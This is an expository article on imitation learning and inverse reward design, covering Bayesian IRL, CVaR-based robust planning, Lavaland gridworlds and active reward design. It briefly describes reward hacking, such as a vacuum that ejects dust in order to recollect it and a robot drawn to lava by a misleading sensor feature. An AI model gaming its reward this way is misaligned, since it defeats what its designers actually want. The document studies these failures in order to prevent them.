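# Toy environments as testbeds for robust and risk-aware imitation learning

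## Learning a reward from demonstrations, and why caution is tested on small maps

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from examples of behaviour. Engineers use it when they can show what they want more easily than they can write it down. Driving is the usual example. A competent driver balances speed against following distance, lane changes and the safety of pedestrians. But Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conceded that although they could drive, they could not confidently specify a reward function (a rule that scores states or actions) for driving well.

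However, examples rarely show exactly what the person wanted. Recordings from dry roads, for instance, don't show how strongly the driver would have wanted to avoid ice. Some learning methods therefore consider several possible goals and act cautiously where those goals conflict. Researchers usually test such methods first in toy environments, which are tasks small enough that the experimenter knows the true goal, the best behaviour and the cause of any failure. A common one is the gridworld, in which an agent (the robot or program that acts) moves between the cells of a small two-dimensional grid.

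The right amount of caution depends on the task. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) compares a self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object on the road with a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should slow down or change lanes, but the robot can reasonably keep vacuuming because a mistake about the floor would do little harm.

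### A robot, a yard and one strange cell

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of tasks such as a delivery robot crossing a yard of square cells. Each cell is a state, a situation the robot can be in, and the four compass moves are its actions. The MDP also includes a starting point, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function that scores what the robot does, and a discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. The robot's return is the total reward it collects after discounting. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, including those the robot is unlikely to reach.

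Each step in this yard carries a penalty of 1, and the arithmetic below ignores discounting. Walls leave two routes to the gate. The short route takes 4 steps, one of them onto a surface that the robot has never seen a person walk on. The long route takes 8 steps over familiar paving. The unfamiliar surface carries either no extra penalty or a penalty of 30, and the robot does not know which.

### Copying the actions or inferring the goal

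The simplest way to learn from a demonstrator is behavioural cloning, which records the action the person took in each state and trains a model to predict it. In the lecture *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) calls the method simple but not robust, since the training data contain only the states that the teacher happened to visit. A robot that slips one cell off the demonstrated path has no example to follow, so it has to guess its next move and may move further away. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) cite a known result that the regret of cloning, its shortfall against good behaviour, can grow with the square of the task's length. A cloned policy also holds no information on why the person took a particular route, so if someone moves the walls, it provides no basis for planning a new route.

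Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that would explain the demonstrations. The robot can then use it to plan on a changed map. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) similarly argues that a reward passed from one agent to another remains a useful basis when the second agent's problem differs mildly, for example by containing additional states. The strange cell is one such state, but the robot needs a value for it and no demonstration supplies one.

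Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called the general problem degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. Number the actions so that the demonstrator's choice in every state is a1. Then, as Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, sets out, her policy is optimal for a list of rewards R exactly when every other action a satisfies

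(P_a1 − P_a) (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0,

where P_a holds the transition probabilities under action a, I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. The product (I − γP_a1)⁻¹R gives the value of each state if the robot keeps following the demonstrator. The inequality therefore requires that her action lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as any alternative would. If R passes the test, so does 2R. So does a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good.

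Ng and Russell used two tie-breakers to choose among the candidates. They preferred rewards that made the demonstrated actions better than the next-best ones by a wide margin, and they preferred small rewards, which pushes most entries to zero. Both are sensible ways to get a single answer, but neither comes from the person's behaviour. In the yard, a preference for small rewards would tend to set the extra penalty for the strange surface to zero, and the robot would walk straight over it.

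More recordings of the same walk do not help, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can supply the missing information for a class of problems with entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for acting randomly. For the robot, this would mean watching the person cross a second yard that has the strange surface.

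Abbeel and Ng showed how a robot can learn from a demonstrator without knowing the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R = w · φ, and looked for a policy whose expected discounted feature totals μ(π) lie within a small distance ε of the demonstrator's totals μ_E. The difference in return is w · μ(π) − w · μ_E, which cannot exceed ε if w has length at most 1, so the robot does about as well as the demonstrator whatever the weights are. This guarantee covers the task she demonstrated. It is much less useful for a new surface, where her feature total is zero only because she never had the chance to step on it.

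### Giving each reward function a probability

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping every candidate reward and assigning each a probability. They show why this is needed with a four-state problem in which the expert keeps returning to one state, where her preferred action either keeps her in place or moves her at random to one of two other states. A high reward on any of those three states would explain her behavior.

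Their method starts from a prior, the probabilities given to reward functions before any demonstration. It then assumes that the demonstrator usually, but not always, picks good actions:

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(c · Q*(s, a, R)).

Here Q*(s, a, R) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and c represents confidence in the demonstrator's skill. The posterior over rewards is the prior multiplied by the probability of each recorded action, rescaled to sum to 1.

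In the yard example, suppose the prior is 0.9 for a harmless surface and 0.1 for a harmful one with a penalty of 30, and that the fork between the two routes is a single final choice. The robot sees the person take the long way round. With c = 1, she would do so with probability only about 0.02 if the surface were harmless, and almost certainly if it were harmful, so this one observation raises the probability of a harmful surface from 0.1 to about 0.86. With c = 0.1, which describes a careless walker, the same detour raises it only to about 0.2.

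Now suppose she had walked in a yard without the strange surface. Both reward functions then make her actions equally likely, so the posterior stays at 0.9 and 0.1. Any caution the robot shows depends entirely on the prior, which someone had to choose. Ramachandran and Amir offer several, including a uniform prior, a Laplacian prior for problems where most states have negligible rewards, and a prior with peaks at high and low values for problems built around a goal. They also prove that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, so the tie-breakers in that 2000 algorithm were in effect a prior too.

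Computing the posterior exactly is hard even for simple priors, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, keeps one reward function and its optimal policy, proposes a slightly different reward, and checks whether the old policy is still optimal. If it isn't, a few steps of planning usually make it optimal again. The sampler then accepts or rejects the proposal with a probability that depends on how well each reward fits the data. The output is a long list of reward functions in which the probable ones appear often.

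All this planning takes a lot of computation. Brown and colleagues note that Bayesian IRL typically solves an MDP repeatedly, which makes a posterior difficult to obtain in complex control tasks. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces this obstacle by presenting a sampler whose steps need much less computation and which also works in continuous spaces. A posterior can also come from a person's preferences between demonstrations or, in inverse reward design, from the imperfect reward function that a designer wrote down.

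A robot can have a posterior over reward functions and still plan without caution. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the best average return over the posterior is the optimal policy for the average reward function. This holds because a fixed policy's return is linear in the rewards, so its average return equals its return under the average reward function. In the yard, the average extra cost of the strange surface is 0.1 × 30 = 3, and a robot that plans for the best average return treats the cell as if its extra cost were known to be 3. A robot that plans for the single most probable reward function assumes no extra cost. Both robots cross, and neither gives separate weight to the possible cost of 30.

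### Doubt about the reward is a different risk from chance

Reward uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, is doubt about which reward function is the true one. Chance risk, or aleatoric uncertainty, comes from random outcomes when the reward function is known. The two can produce identical figures for a single crossing of the yard. Suppose the surface is certainly slippery, and one crossing in ten ends in a fall with a penalty of 30. Now suppose instead that nobody falls, but there is a probability of 0.1 that the surface is a flower bed, in which case every crossing carries the same penalty. In both cases, the short route returns −4 with probability 0.9 and −34 with probability 0.1.

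The two cases differ over a hundred crossings. On the slippery surface, about ten crossings go badly and the total is roughly −700, against −800 for the long route, so the short cut is better. On the possible flower bed, the total is either −400 or −3,400. Repetition doesn't average out this risk, because if crossing is a mistake, the robot makes it every time. One more demonstration, or a question to the owner, can resolve the uncertainty about the flower bed, but learning more about the owner's wishes doesn't make the robot less likely to slip.

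Much of the earlier work on risk-sensitive IRL deals with the risk from random transitions. Javed and colleagues describe these methods as assuming a risk-averse demonstrator and matching her attitude to that risk, and they see no clear way to adapt them to uncertainty about the reward. The approach they share with Brown and colleagues first computes the policy's expected return under each candidate reward function, which averages over random events such as slips and falls. It then measures risk across the candidates. A robot built this way is careful about flower beds, whose reward is uncertain, but slippery ground affects its choices only by changing the expected returns.

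### Value at risk, CVaR and the soft-robust objective

One way to make a plan sensitive to bad possibilities is to measure its value at risk, or VaR, which is the highest result that a policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least alpha. With alpha = 0.9, the short route has a value at risk of −4, since it does at least that well in nine cases out of ten. The costly surface doesn't affect this value, and still wouldn't if its cost were 3,000 instead of 30. Brown and colleagues object to value at risk partly because it ignores such rare disasters. They also object that finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method does it efficiently for large problems.

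Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result over the worst cases, where alpha sets the share of cases included. An alpha of 0.95 includes the worst 5%, and an alpha of 0.9 includes the worst 10%. The short route's CVaR at alpha = 0.9 is −34.

The textbook formula for CVaR averages all results at or below the value at risk, and it fails when the posterior is a finite list of reward functions. In the yard every result is at or below −4, so the formula would return the plain average of −7. Both groups of researchers therefore use a definition that holds for any distribution:

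CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of ( σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) ).

With alpha = 0.8 and σ = −4, the return falls short of σ by 30 with probability 0.1, so the average shortfall is 3. Dividing by 0.2 gives 15, and −4 − 15 = −19. No other σ gives a higher value. Averaging the worst 20% of cases directly also gives −19, because half of them return −34 and half return −4.

Worst-case planning, also called maxmin planning, ignores the probabilities and chooses the behaviour whose worst result across the candidate reward functions is best. Here it chooses the long route, whose worst result is −8, over the short route, whose worst result is −34. It would make the same choice if the probability of the costly surface were one in a thousand. At those odds the short route's CVaR is −4.6 even with alpha = 0.95, so a planner that maximised only CVaR would cross. Brown and colleagues say worst-case planning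 is well known for producing overly conservative behaviour.

They see trouble in pure CVaR as well. A car that ignores its average performance and optimises only for improbable events might never merge onto a busy highway. Their proposal is the soft-robust objective, a weighted mix:

lambda × (average return) + (1 − lambda) × CVaR.

With lambda = 1 the robot ignores risk, and with lambda = 0 it considers only the worst cases. For small maps with known transitions, Brown and colleagues turn the search for the best policy into a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

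| Route | Surface harmless (0.9) | Surface costs 30 (0.1) | Average | Worst 10% | Worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −4 | −34 | −7 | −34 | −19 |
| Long | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

With alpha = 0.9, the short route scores −7 × lambda − 34 × (1 − lambda) and the long route scores −8. The short route scores higher only if lambda exceeds 26/27, about 0.96, so putting 4% of the weight on the worst cases is enough to select the long route. With alpha = 0.8, the threshold falls to 11/12, about 0.92.

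The choice of alpha therefore matters, although it is usually treated as a convention. With the same posterior and the same risk preference (lambda = 0.95), the robot takes the long way if alpha is 0.9 and crosses the strange surface if alpha is 0.8. Below alpha = 0.25, it crosses at every value of lambda. The designer sets both numbers instead of learning them from the demonstrations, so a report that a method behaves cautiously means little without them.

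### Why researchers start with small maps

The yard example depended on knowing things that a real robot's engineers would not know, and small navigation tasks are useful mainly because they make this knowledge available. The experimenter writes the true reward function, hides it from the learner and later uses it to score the learner's behavior. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid and in a driving simulator, where it learned five driving styles from two minutes of demonstration each, including one that hit as many cars as possible. On the grid, they could report the learner's performance as a fraction of the expert's. Nobody had specified a true reward for the simulator, so there they compared feature totals, such as the rate of collisions and the time in each lane, and judged by eye that the styles matched.

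A small map also allows exact planning. Abbeel and Ng's grid had 128 by 128 cells, few enough for a standard algorithm to compute the optimal policy for any reward they tried. If a robot then takes a bad path, the cause must be the reward it inferred or the objective it optimised. On a large task with approximate planning, the planner could also be the cause. A small problem also makes it possible to check the posterior over rewards. For a problem with 16 states, Ramachandran and Amir compared their sampled rewards with the true rewards that generated the same expert trajectory, and the two scatter plots looked very similar.

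The remaining reasons are practical. A cautious choice appears on the map as a path that bends around a cell, which a reader can check at a glance. Brown and colleagues say they kept their case studies simple "for the sake of interpretability". Their solver also handled problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a personal laptop, so a researcher can test many values of lambda or average over many random maps. The experiments have no camera errors or motor slip unless the experimenter adds them, so they don't show whether a result would carry over to a robot that has both.

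Testing on small maps goes back to the first IRL papers. One of Ng and Russell's test problems was a 5 by 5 grid. According to Sambuz's slides *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent started in the bottom-left square, the top-right square carried a reward of 1, and each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. The slides also report a continuous version of the grid, where the policy from the learned reward disagreed with the truly optimal one in 3% to 10% of cases, but the two did not differ significantly in quality under the true reward. Judging whether such disagreements are harmless requires knowing the true reward.

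Abbeel and Ng kept the 30% noise and divided their larger grid into 64 square blocks, a few of which carried random positive rewards. They compared their method with a learner that copied the expert's action in states that appeared in the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere. Their method came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than copying needed. It needed fewer still when the experimenters specified in advance which blocks carried a reward, but a real demonstrator's data would not contain that information.

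Grids are still used to test IRL software, and their small size does not remove ambiguity about the reward. *Gridworld navigation*, from the documentation of the current package econirl, scores methods by how closely they reproduce behaviour, because the separate reward parameters cannot be identified on its grid. The early grids did not test caution. Ng and Russell, and later Abbeel and Ng, wanted to know whether a learner could recover competent behaviour, and their demonstrators moved on the same map as the learner. To study caution, later researchers had to add a kind of cell that was missing from the human's data.

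## Lavaland: a terrain the designer forgot

Lavaland is a family of gridworlds containing lava, a terrain the designer left out of the reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduces it with the story of Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to travel to a target. She expects the robot to encounter grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours short trips and penalises grass. But the robot ends up working somewhere that also has lava. Alice never thought of lava, so her function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the function literally drives straight into it.

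The human's data here is a proxy reward, a reward function written by a designer that may differ from what she wants. A proxy can fail because it leaves something out, as Alice's does, and researchers call the resulting damage a negative side effect. It can also fail through reward hacking, where the agent scores highly without doing the job. For example, a vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust might eject the dust and collect it again.

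### Reading a reward function as evidence

Alice tested her function on maps without lava. On those maps, a function that penalises lava heavily produces the same behaviour as one that ignores it, so her choice of the second is no evidence that she considers lava harmless. Inverse reward design works backwards from the proxy, and from the map she wrote it for, to the reward function she had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the way a listener interprets a phrase in light of what else the speaker could have said. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

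The formal model assumes that the designer is fallible but competent. She is more likely to write a proxy if the behaviour it produces on the training map scores well under the true reward:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w\* · φ̃).

Here w̃ holds the weights of the proxy, w\* holds the weights of the true reward, and M̃ is the training map. The vector φ̃ contains the expected feature totals, such as steps on dirt and steps on grass, when the robot follows the proxy on M̃. The formula has the same form as Ramachandran and Amir's model of a demonstrator, except that a reward function replaces the action, and β, the confidence in the designer's skill, replaces c.

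Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one around a lawn and one across it, and Alice can write only two proxies, one for each route. She writes the one that sends the robot around the lawn. The true reward could be A or B. Under A, the route around scores −6 and the route across scores −10. B penalises grass less, so the scores are −6 and −4. With β = 1, a designer who wanted A would write this proxy with probability about 0.98, and one who wanted B would write it with probability about 0.12. If A and B started out equally likely, the probability of A is now about 0.89. With β = 0.1, which describes a careless designer, the probability of A is only about 0.57.

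Candidate A can be split into two versions, one with a penalty of 30 for lava and one with no penalty. Neither route touches lava, so the two versions keep their prior relative probabilities, as with the strange surface in the yard.

The calculation divides by a normalising constant, which for candidate A is e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹⁰. Each term is the exponential of the score A gives to the route the robot would take under one of the proxies Alice might have written. Without this division, a candidate that added 100 to the score of every route would look far more probable than A, although it ranks the routes in the same order. The sum is easy to compute with two proxies, but real designers choose from a very large or infinite set, and each term requires solving a planning problem.

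Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. Their first, Sample-Z, draws a limited number of random weight vectors, plans with each one on the training map and adds up the results. They found that including the candidate reward among the samples helped.

The second approximation, MaxEnt-Z, sums over all paths through the training map instead of over proxies. It borrows its constant from maximum entropy IRL, which assumes that a demonstrator's probability of taking a path grows exponentially with the path's reward. In practice, the robot follows Alice's proxy on the training map, records its own feature totals, and runs ordinary IRL as if it had watched β demonstrations with those totals. The method therefore treats Alice's reward function only as a set of examples of good behaviour on one map.

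### Four versions of the map

The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, so the ratio of dirt to grass stayed the same and lava was the only new terrain. The researchers generated the layouts at random but made neighbouring cells more likely to be the same type.

In the side-effect version, the robot has four indicator features, one each for target, grass, dirt and lava. The experimenters picked the proxy's weights uniformly at random. Since the lava indicator is always zero in training, every lava weight fits the training behaviour equally well.

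The reward-hacking version has six features from two sensors, each with its own indicators for target, grass and dirt. The sensors agree on every training cell. On lava, the first sensor reports grass and the second reports target, so a proxy that relies on the second sensor rewards lava as if it were the target. However, a reward function with the same weights on the first sensor would have produced the same training behaviour and is just as probable. A robot that plans cautiously over both possibilities heads for the cell that both sensors report as target.

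A robot encountering lava for the first time wouldn't normally have a lava indicator, so the other two versions remove it. Instead, the robot observes 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a Gaussian distribution whose mean and spread depend on the terrain. Alice wants to give the target +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2. In the raw-observation version, she fits a linear formula that predicts these values from the 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three terrains she knows. In the classifier version, she trains a program to label each cell as target, dirt or grass, and assigns her values to the labels.

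A robot can be uncertain about a terrain even when it has no feature for that terrain. A reward function that is linear in 50 numbers has 50 weights. If all cells of one terrain looked identical, the rewards of target, dirt and grass would fix at most three combinations of those weights and leave at least 47 free. Lava's reward will generally depend on the free combinations, so reward functions that agree about the three known terrains can disagree widely about lava.

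### What happened on the test maps

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell, comparing a robot that followed the proxy literally with robots that used inverse reward design under each approximation. In the two versions with terrain indicators, inverse reward design reduced both side effects and reward hacking, and they describe the avoidance as reliable. The raw-observation version gave essentially the same pattern. They show the shares in a bar chart without stating the values.

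The classifier version was much harder for every method. The classifier has no label for lava, so it must label each lava cell as target, dirt or grass. If it chose among the three evenly, a map with five lava cells would have an 87% chance of containing at least one false target. Inverse reward design also did worse because classification discards information. The inference had to use a linear function of the raw numbers to reproduce behaviour that the robot had planned on labels, while also finding the right uncertainty about lava. This version is closest to ordinary engineering practice, since designers often define rewards on the output of a perception system.

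The measure counts only entries into lava, which limits what the good results establish. A robot that never left its starting cell would score perfectly. The example maps show the cautious robot reaching the target, but the reported shares don't show how often it did so or how long it took. The robot also received an exact copy of the map on which Alice had tested her function, which the method requires. A real engineer may have no complete record of the situations she had in mind.

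### Worst cases along a path

A posterior alone does not make a robot cautious, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled reward functions from it and planned for the worst of them, instead of using CVaR. In their appendix, they compare choosing one worst reward function for the whole path with choosing a new one at every step.

Suppose a short path crosses one cell of lava and one of quicksand, and the sample contains two reward functions. One gives lava −10 and quicksand 0, and the other reverses these values. The path's total reward is −10 under either function, but taking the worst value at each step gives −20. If a safe detour has a total reward of −15, a robot that plans for the worst total over the whole path crosses both hazards, while one that plans for the worst value at each step takes the detour.

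The step-by-step method worked substantially better, and the researchers suspect that sampling is the reason. Judging a whole path properly requires the sample to include a single reward function that has the worst value for every terrain at once. The step-by-step method requires only one bad value for each terrain, and these can come from different reward functions. Suppose one reward function in ten penalises lava, one in ten penalises quicksand, and the two are independent. A sample of 20 then has an 88% chance of including a function that penalises lava, but only an 18% chance of including one that penalises both.

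No reward function in the sample gives the step-by-step total of −20, so the robot is planning as if the designer's wishes could change at each step. That assumption is hard to defend as a description of Alice, but easier as protection against a sample that is too small. A better sampler might remove the advantage of working step by step.

### Worst-case planning needs a reference point

Their other finding concerns the zero point of a feature, which is usually arbitrary. An engineer can measure height from the floor or from sea level, and the robot's behaviour shouldn't depend on the choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the features on the training map doesn't change the posterior in inverse reward design. With worst-case planning, however, the robot's behaviour can change with the zero point.

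Suppose two actions have feature values 3 and 2, and the weight is equally likely to be 1 or −0.5. The first action scores 3 or −1.5 and the second scores 2 or −1, so the second has the better worst case. If we subtract 3 from both features, the first action scores 0 under either weight and the second scores −1 or 0.5, so the first now has the better worst case. The average weight is 0.25, so the first action has the better average score both before and after the subtraction.

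| Feature values | Action 1 (weight 1, weight −0.5) | Action 2 (weight 1, weight −0.5) | Best worst case | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 3, −1.5 | 2, −1 | Action 2 | Action 1 |
| 0 and −1, after subtracting 3 | 0, 0 | −1, 0.5 | Action 1 | Action 1 |
| 1 and 0, after subtracting 2 | 1, −0.5 | 0, 0 | Action 2 | Action 1 |

Subtracting 3 lowers both actions' scores by 3 under the first weight and raises both by 1.5 under the second. The gap between the actions stays the same under each weight, but a different weight now gives the worst case. An action whose features are all zero has an advantage because its score is certain. The robot will choose it unless every candidate reward function favours the alternative.

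The planner therefore has to compare each score with something meaningful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested three reference points:

- The initial state, which receives a score of zero under every reward function. A robot that is very unsure about its reward then tends to stay where it is.
- The feature totals from the training map, which make the robot try to repeat what it would have experienced there.
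- The other paths available on the test map, so that a path scores well if it compares well with the alternatives under every reward function.

The training totals worked best. The researchers attribute this to the similarity of the training and test maps, so a path much like the training path usually still exists on the test map. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. They also made these comparisons on the side-effect and reward-hacking versions before running the main experiment, so they had already seen the planner's settings work on half of the test. Brown, Niekum and Petrik later used a demonstrator's own performance as the reference.

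### Gold, colours and other limits

The posterior for an unseen terrain includes high rewards as well as low ones, but worst-case planning uses only the low ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. Experiments in Lavaland can't show this drawback because the only unfamiliar terrain there is harmful.

Some later work measures failure with the same limitation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes weakening an agent's learning updates wherever the proxy reward is likely to be wrong. It scores a policy by the average difference between proxy and true reward over the states the policy visits, so an agent that never goes near the gold is not penalized for missing it.

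The method also needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that perceives terrain as red, green and blue values and considers only linear reward functions. On their maps, the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. Pure yellow is red plus green, so a linear function must give yellow the sum of the rewards for red and green. If the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, lava has to be worth 1.2. Every candidate that fits the known terrains then rates lava above the target, so being cautious across the candidates can't help the robot avoid lava.

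Their model of the designer is also simple. It treats her errors as random, whereas a real engineer may make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. The experiment used only simulated designers. The researchers expected that asking the designer questions would be the key to using the posterior well.

Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives a more general reason to keep asking. It identifies conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete description of a person's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses for that person. One remedy it proposes is to let the person revise the incentives over time.

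### Asking about behaviour that is not the best

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turned reward design into a series of questions. In its example, Alice adjusts the reward function of a program that buys flights until it picks a $7 nonstop flight in training. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the program never chose one. Inverse reward design learns that the $7 flight is best, but not whether she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

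The program can find out by restricting her options. It offers her two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One would lead to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that she dislikes overnight travel. With a perfectly rational designer and five possible reward functions, ordinary inverse reward design has five possible outcomes, while pairwise questions can establish a complete ranking of the five, which has 120 possible orders.

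Mindermann and colleagues choose the question whose answer should give the most information about Alice's true reward. They measure this as the uncertainty about her answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if her true reward were known, so that the program doesn't waste questions on choices she finds arbitrary. Alice either picks from a short list of reward functions or sets the weights of a few features while the program fixes the rest.

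Besides flight shopping, they used a 10 by 10 grid called Chilly World, with random walls and 20 objects that the robot should approach or avoid to different degrees. The robot asked 20 questions about one training map, and the researchers then tested it on 100 new maps. They measured its regret, the reward it lost compared with a robot that knew the true reward function. Small questions, even randomly chosen ones, led to lower regret than full inverse reward design after as few as five answers. Active selection did substantially better than random selection, and a method that built each question one option at a time matched a search through 10,000 random questions while using less computation.

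In another experiment, the true reward included interactions between features, but the program's candidates were all simple weighted sums, so none of them was right. The program ended up with little uncertainty left about its answer and still performed badly on the test maps. When the candidates did include interactions, the program could learn them from questions about simple weighted sums.

The simulated designer made these tests easier than real use would be. Her answers contained exactly the amount of error that the inference assumed, and she judged long lists as accurately as short ones. The test maps also contained the same 20 objects as the training map, in new positions. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't learn the weight of a feature absent from training, such as lava. The robot in these tests planned for the average reward, so it had no protection against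 such a feature either.

### Bringing new maps to the designer

Alice needs to see a map that contains lava to learn about it. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot proposes new environments to the designer. She writes a reward function for each one, which the robot treats as further evidence about what she wants. The robot selects the environment that should reduce its uncertainty most, which tends to be one where the current reward function fails.

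The method was tested on a simplified driving task in which a car has to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and obstacles. With simulated designers, it led to better reward functions than random proposals or a rule that proposed the most crowded roads. In one case, the existing reward function made the car crash on a nearly empty road with two other cars.

He and Dragan also recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution. Since nobody knew the experts' true reward functions, the researchers counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions and leaving the road. The reward functions that resulted from the robot's proposals caused the fewest violations on average. This is better evidence about people than a simulated designer can give, although the count misses some bad driving, such as tailgating.

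The robot can only propose environments that its generator can produce, and an engineer who forgot lava when she wrote the reward function could easily leave it out of the generator too. He and Dragan warn that if real use differs drastically from the development environments, the robot may still fail in unanticipated ways.

### Learning about new terrain during use

In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the robot instead collects maps in batches as it encounters them in use. It asks the designer about each batch and carries the updated posterior into the next one. It plans cautiously until the designer answers.

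The test environment was a 12 by 12 grid with walls and goal cells. Every question in a batch offered the same set of reward functions for all the maps, and a simulated designer answered it separately for each map. With a single training map, the 2018 method approached the best performance after about 50 questions but never identified the true reward completely. The batch method identified it in all three of the following set-ups:

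| Batches | Maps per batch | Questions per batch | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| 11 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 10 |

The last row corresponds to a single question, but the designer has to answer it ten times, once for each map. When Liampas asked for one answer per batch instead, the posterior no longer converged on a reward function. A reward function that works well on one map may work badly on another, so one answer for the whole batch is ambiguous.

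For cautious planning, he compared scoring each cell by its worst sampled reward with scoring it by the average of its sampled rewards minus their variance. Giving the variance a weight of 1 produced the best balance between certainty and lost reward. This score also penalises variance that comes from unusually high rewards. If a surface has a 10% chance of a reward of −30 and otherwise gives 0, its average is −3 and its variance is 81, so it scores −84. If the possible reward is +30 instead, the surface scores −78, still far worse than any ordinary cell.

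Liampas observed the resulting behaviour on his maps, where cautious robots sometimes stayed near the start and ignored the goal. He calls this blindness to success. While the robot was unsure about the reward, caution made its results more predictable but greatly reduced the reward it earned. This loss disappeared only when the posterior had almost settled, and by then a robot without any caution performed just as well.

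In a further test, with six batches of five maps and two questions per batch, he held some features at zero in the early batches and introduced more with each new batch. The robot reached the best performance after about 40 answers. When the robot was very uncertain, the cautious planner had almost half the variance of the ordinary one. This test comes closest to Lavaland's problem because the robot meets a feature missing from all its earlier data and then learns its value.

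It is a little surprising that the robot learned so quickly, because 40 answers, at ten per batch, cover only four of the six batches, and under the schedule Liampas describes, some features would not have appeared yet. A finite list of candidate reward functions could explain this. Each candidate has a weight for every feature, so evidence about familiar features also eliminates possible weights for unfamiliar ones. With a million random candidates and weights from −9 to 9, as in the 2018 experiments, knowing six weights to the nearest whole number would usually leave one candidate, which would also fix the robot's estimate of terrain it had never seen. If that happened here, some of the adaptation came from the limited list of candidates, and a real designer's wishes don't come from such a list.

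## The red and white grid: a demonstration that leaves a cost unknown

In Lavaland, the dangerous terrain never appeared in the designer's data. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* studies terrain that the demonstrator avoids without showing how bad she thinks it is. The test environment is a grid of red and white cells, and the robot doesn't know the cost of either colour. It moves in the four compass directions without slipping, and its task ends at an exit in the bottom-right corner. It sees one demonstration, a path to the exit that stays on white cells.

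The path suggests that red is worse than white, and that the demonstrator wanted to leave the grid. It doesn't show how much worse red is. If she could avoid red without walking any further, a mild dislike of red and a strong one would produce the same path. The demonstration also contains no moves from the top-right part of the grid, where the shortest way out crosses red. A robot that starts there has to decide whether a detour is worth the extra steps.

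Brown and colleagues call their planning method BROIL, after the initials of the paper's title. It takes a list of candidate reward functions and their probabilities, and finds the policy that maximises the soft-robust objective, which is the weighted mix of average return and CVaR from the yard example.

### Planning with visit counts

The yard had only two routes to compare, but on a grid the robot has a choice in every cell, and changing its choice in one cell affects how often it reaches the others. Its return is therefore a complicated function of its action probabilities.

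BROIL avoids this difficulty by describing a policy through its visit counts. The count u(s, a) is the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. With a discount factor of 0.95, a robot that walks straight through three cells has counts of 1, 0.95 and about 0.90 for them. The policy's expected return is the sum of each count multiplied by the reward for that state and action, so doubling a count doubles its contribution.

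The counts have to describe movement that is possible on the map. For every state s, they must satisfy

Σ_a u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_s',a' P(s | s', a') u(s', a').

The left side is the total number of visits to s. On the right, p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the sum counts the visits that lead into s from any state, including s itself. Suppose a robot always starts in one cell and has a 50% chance of staying there at each step. Its visits x to that cell satisfy x = 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 × x, so x is about 1.9.

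Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove that any non-negative counts satisfying these equations belong to some policy. The probability of each action in a cell is that action's count divided by the cell's total. If the robot's visits to a cell consist of 0.6 moves down and 0.2 moves left, it should go down with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

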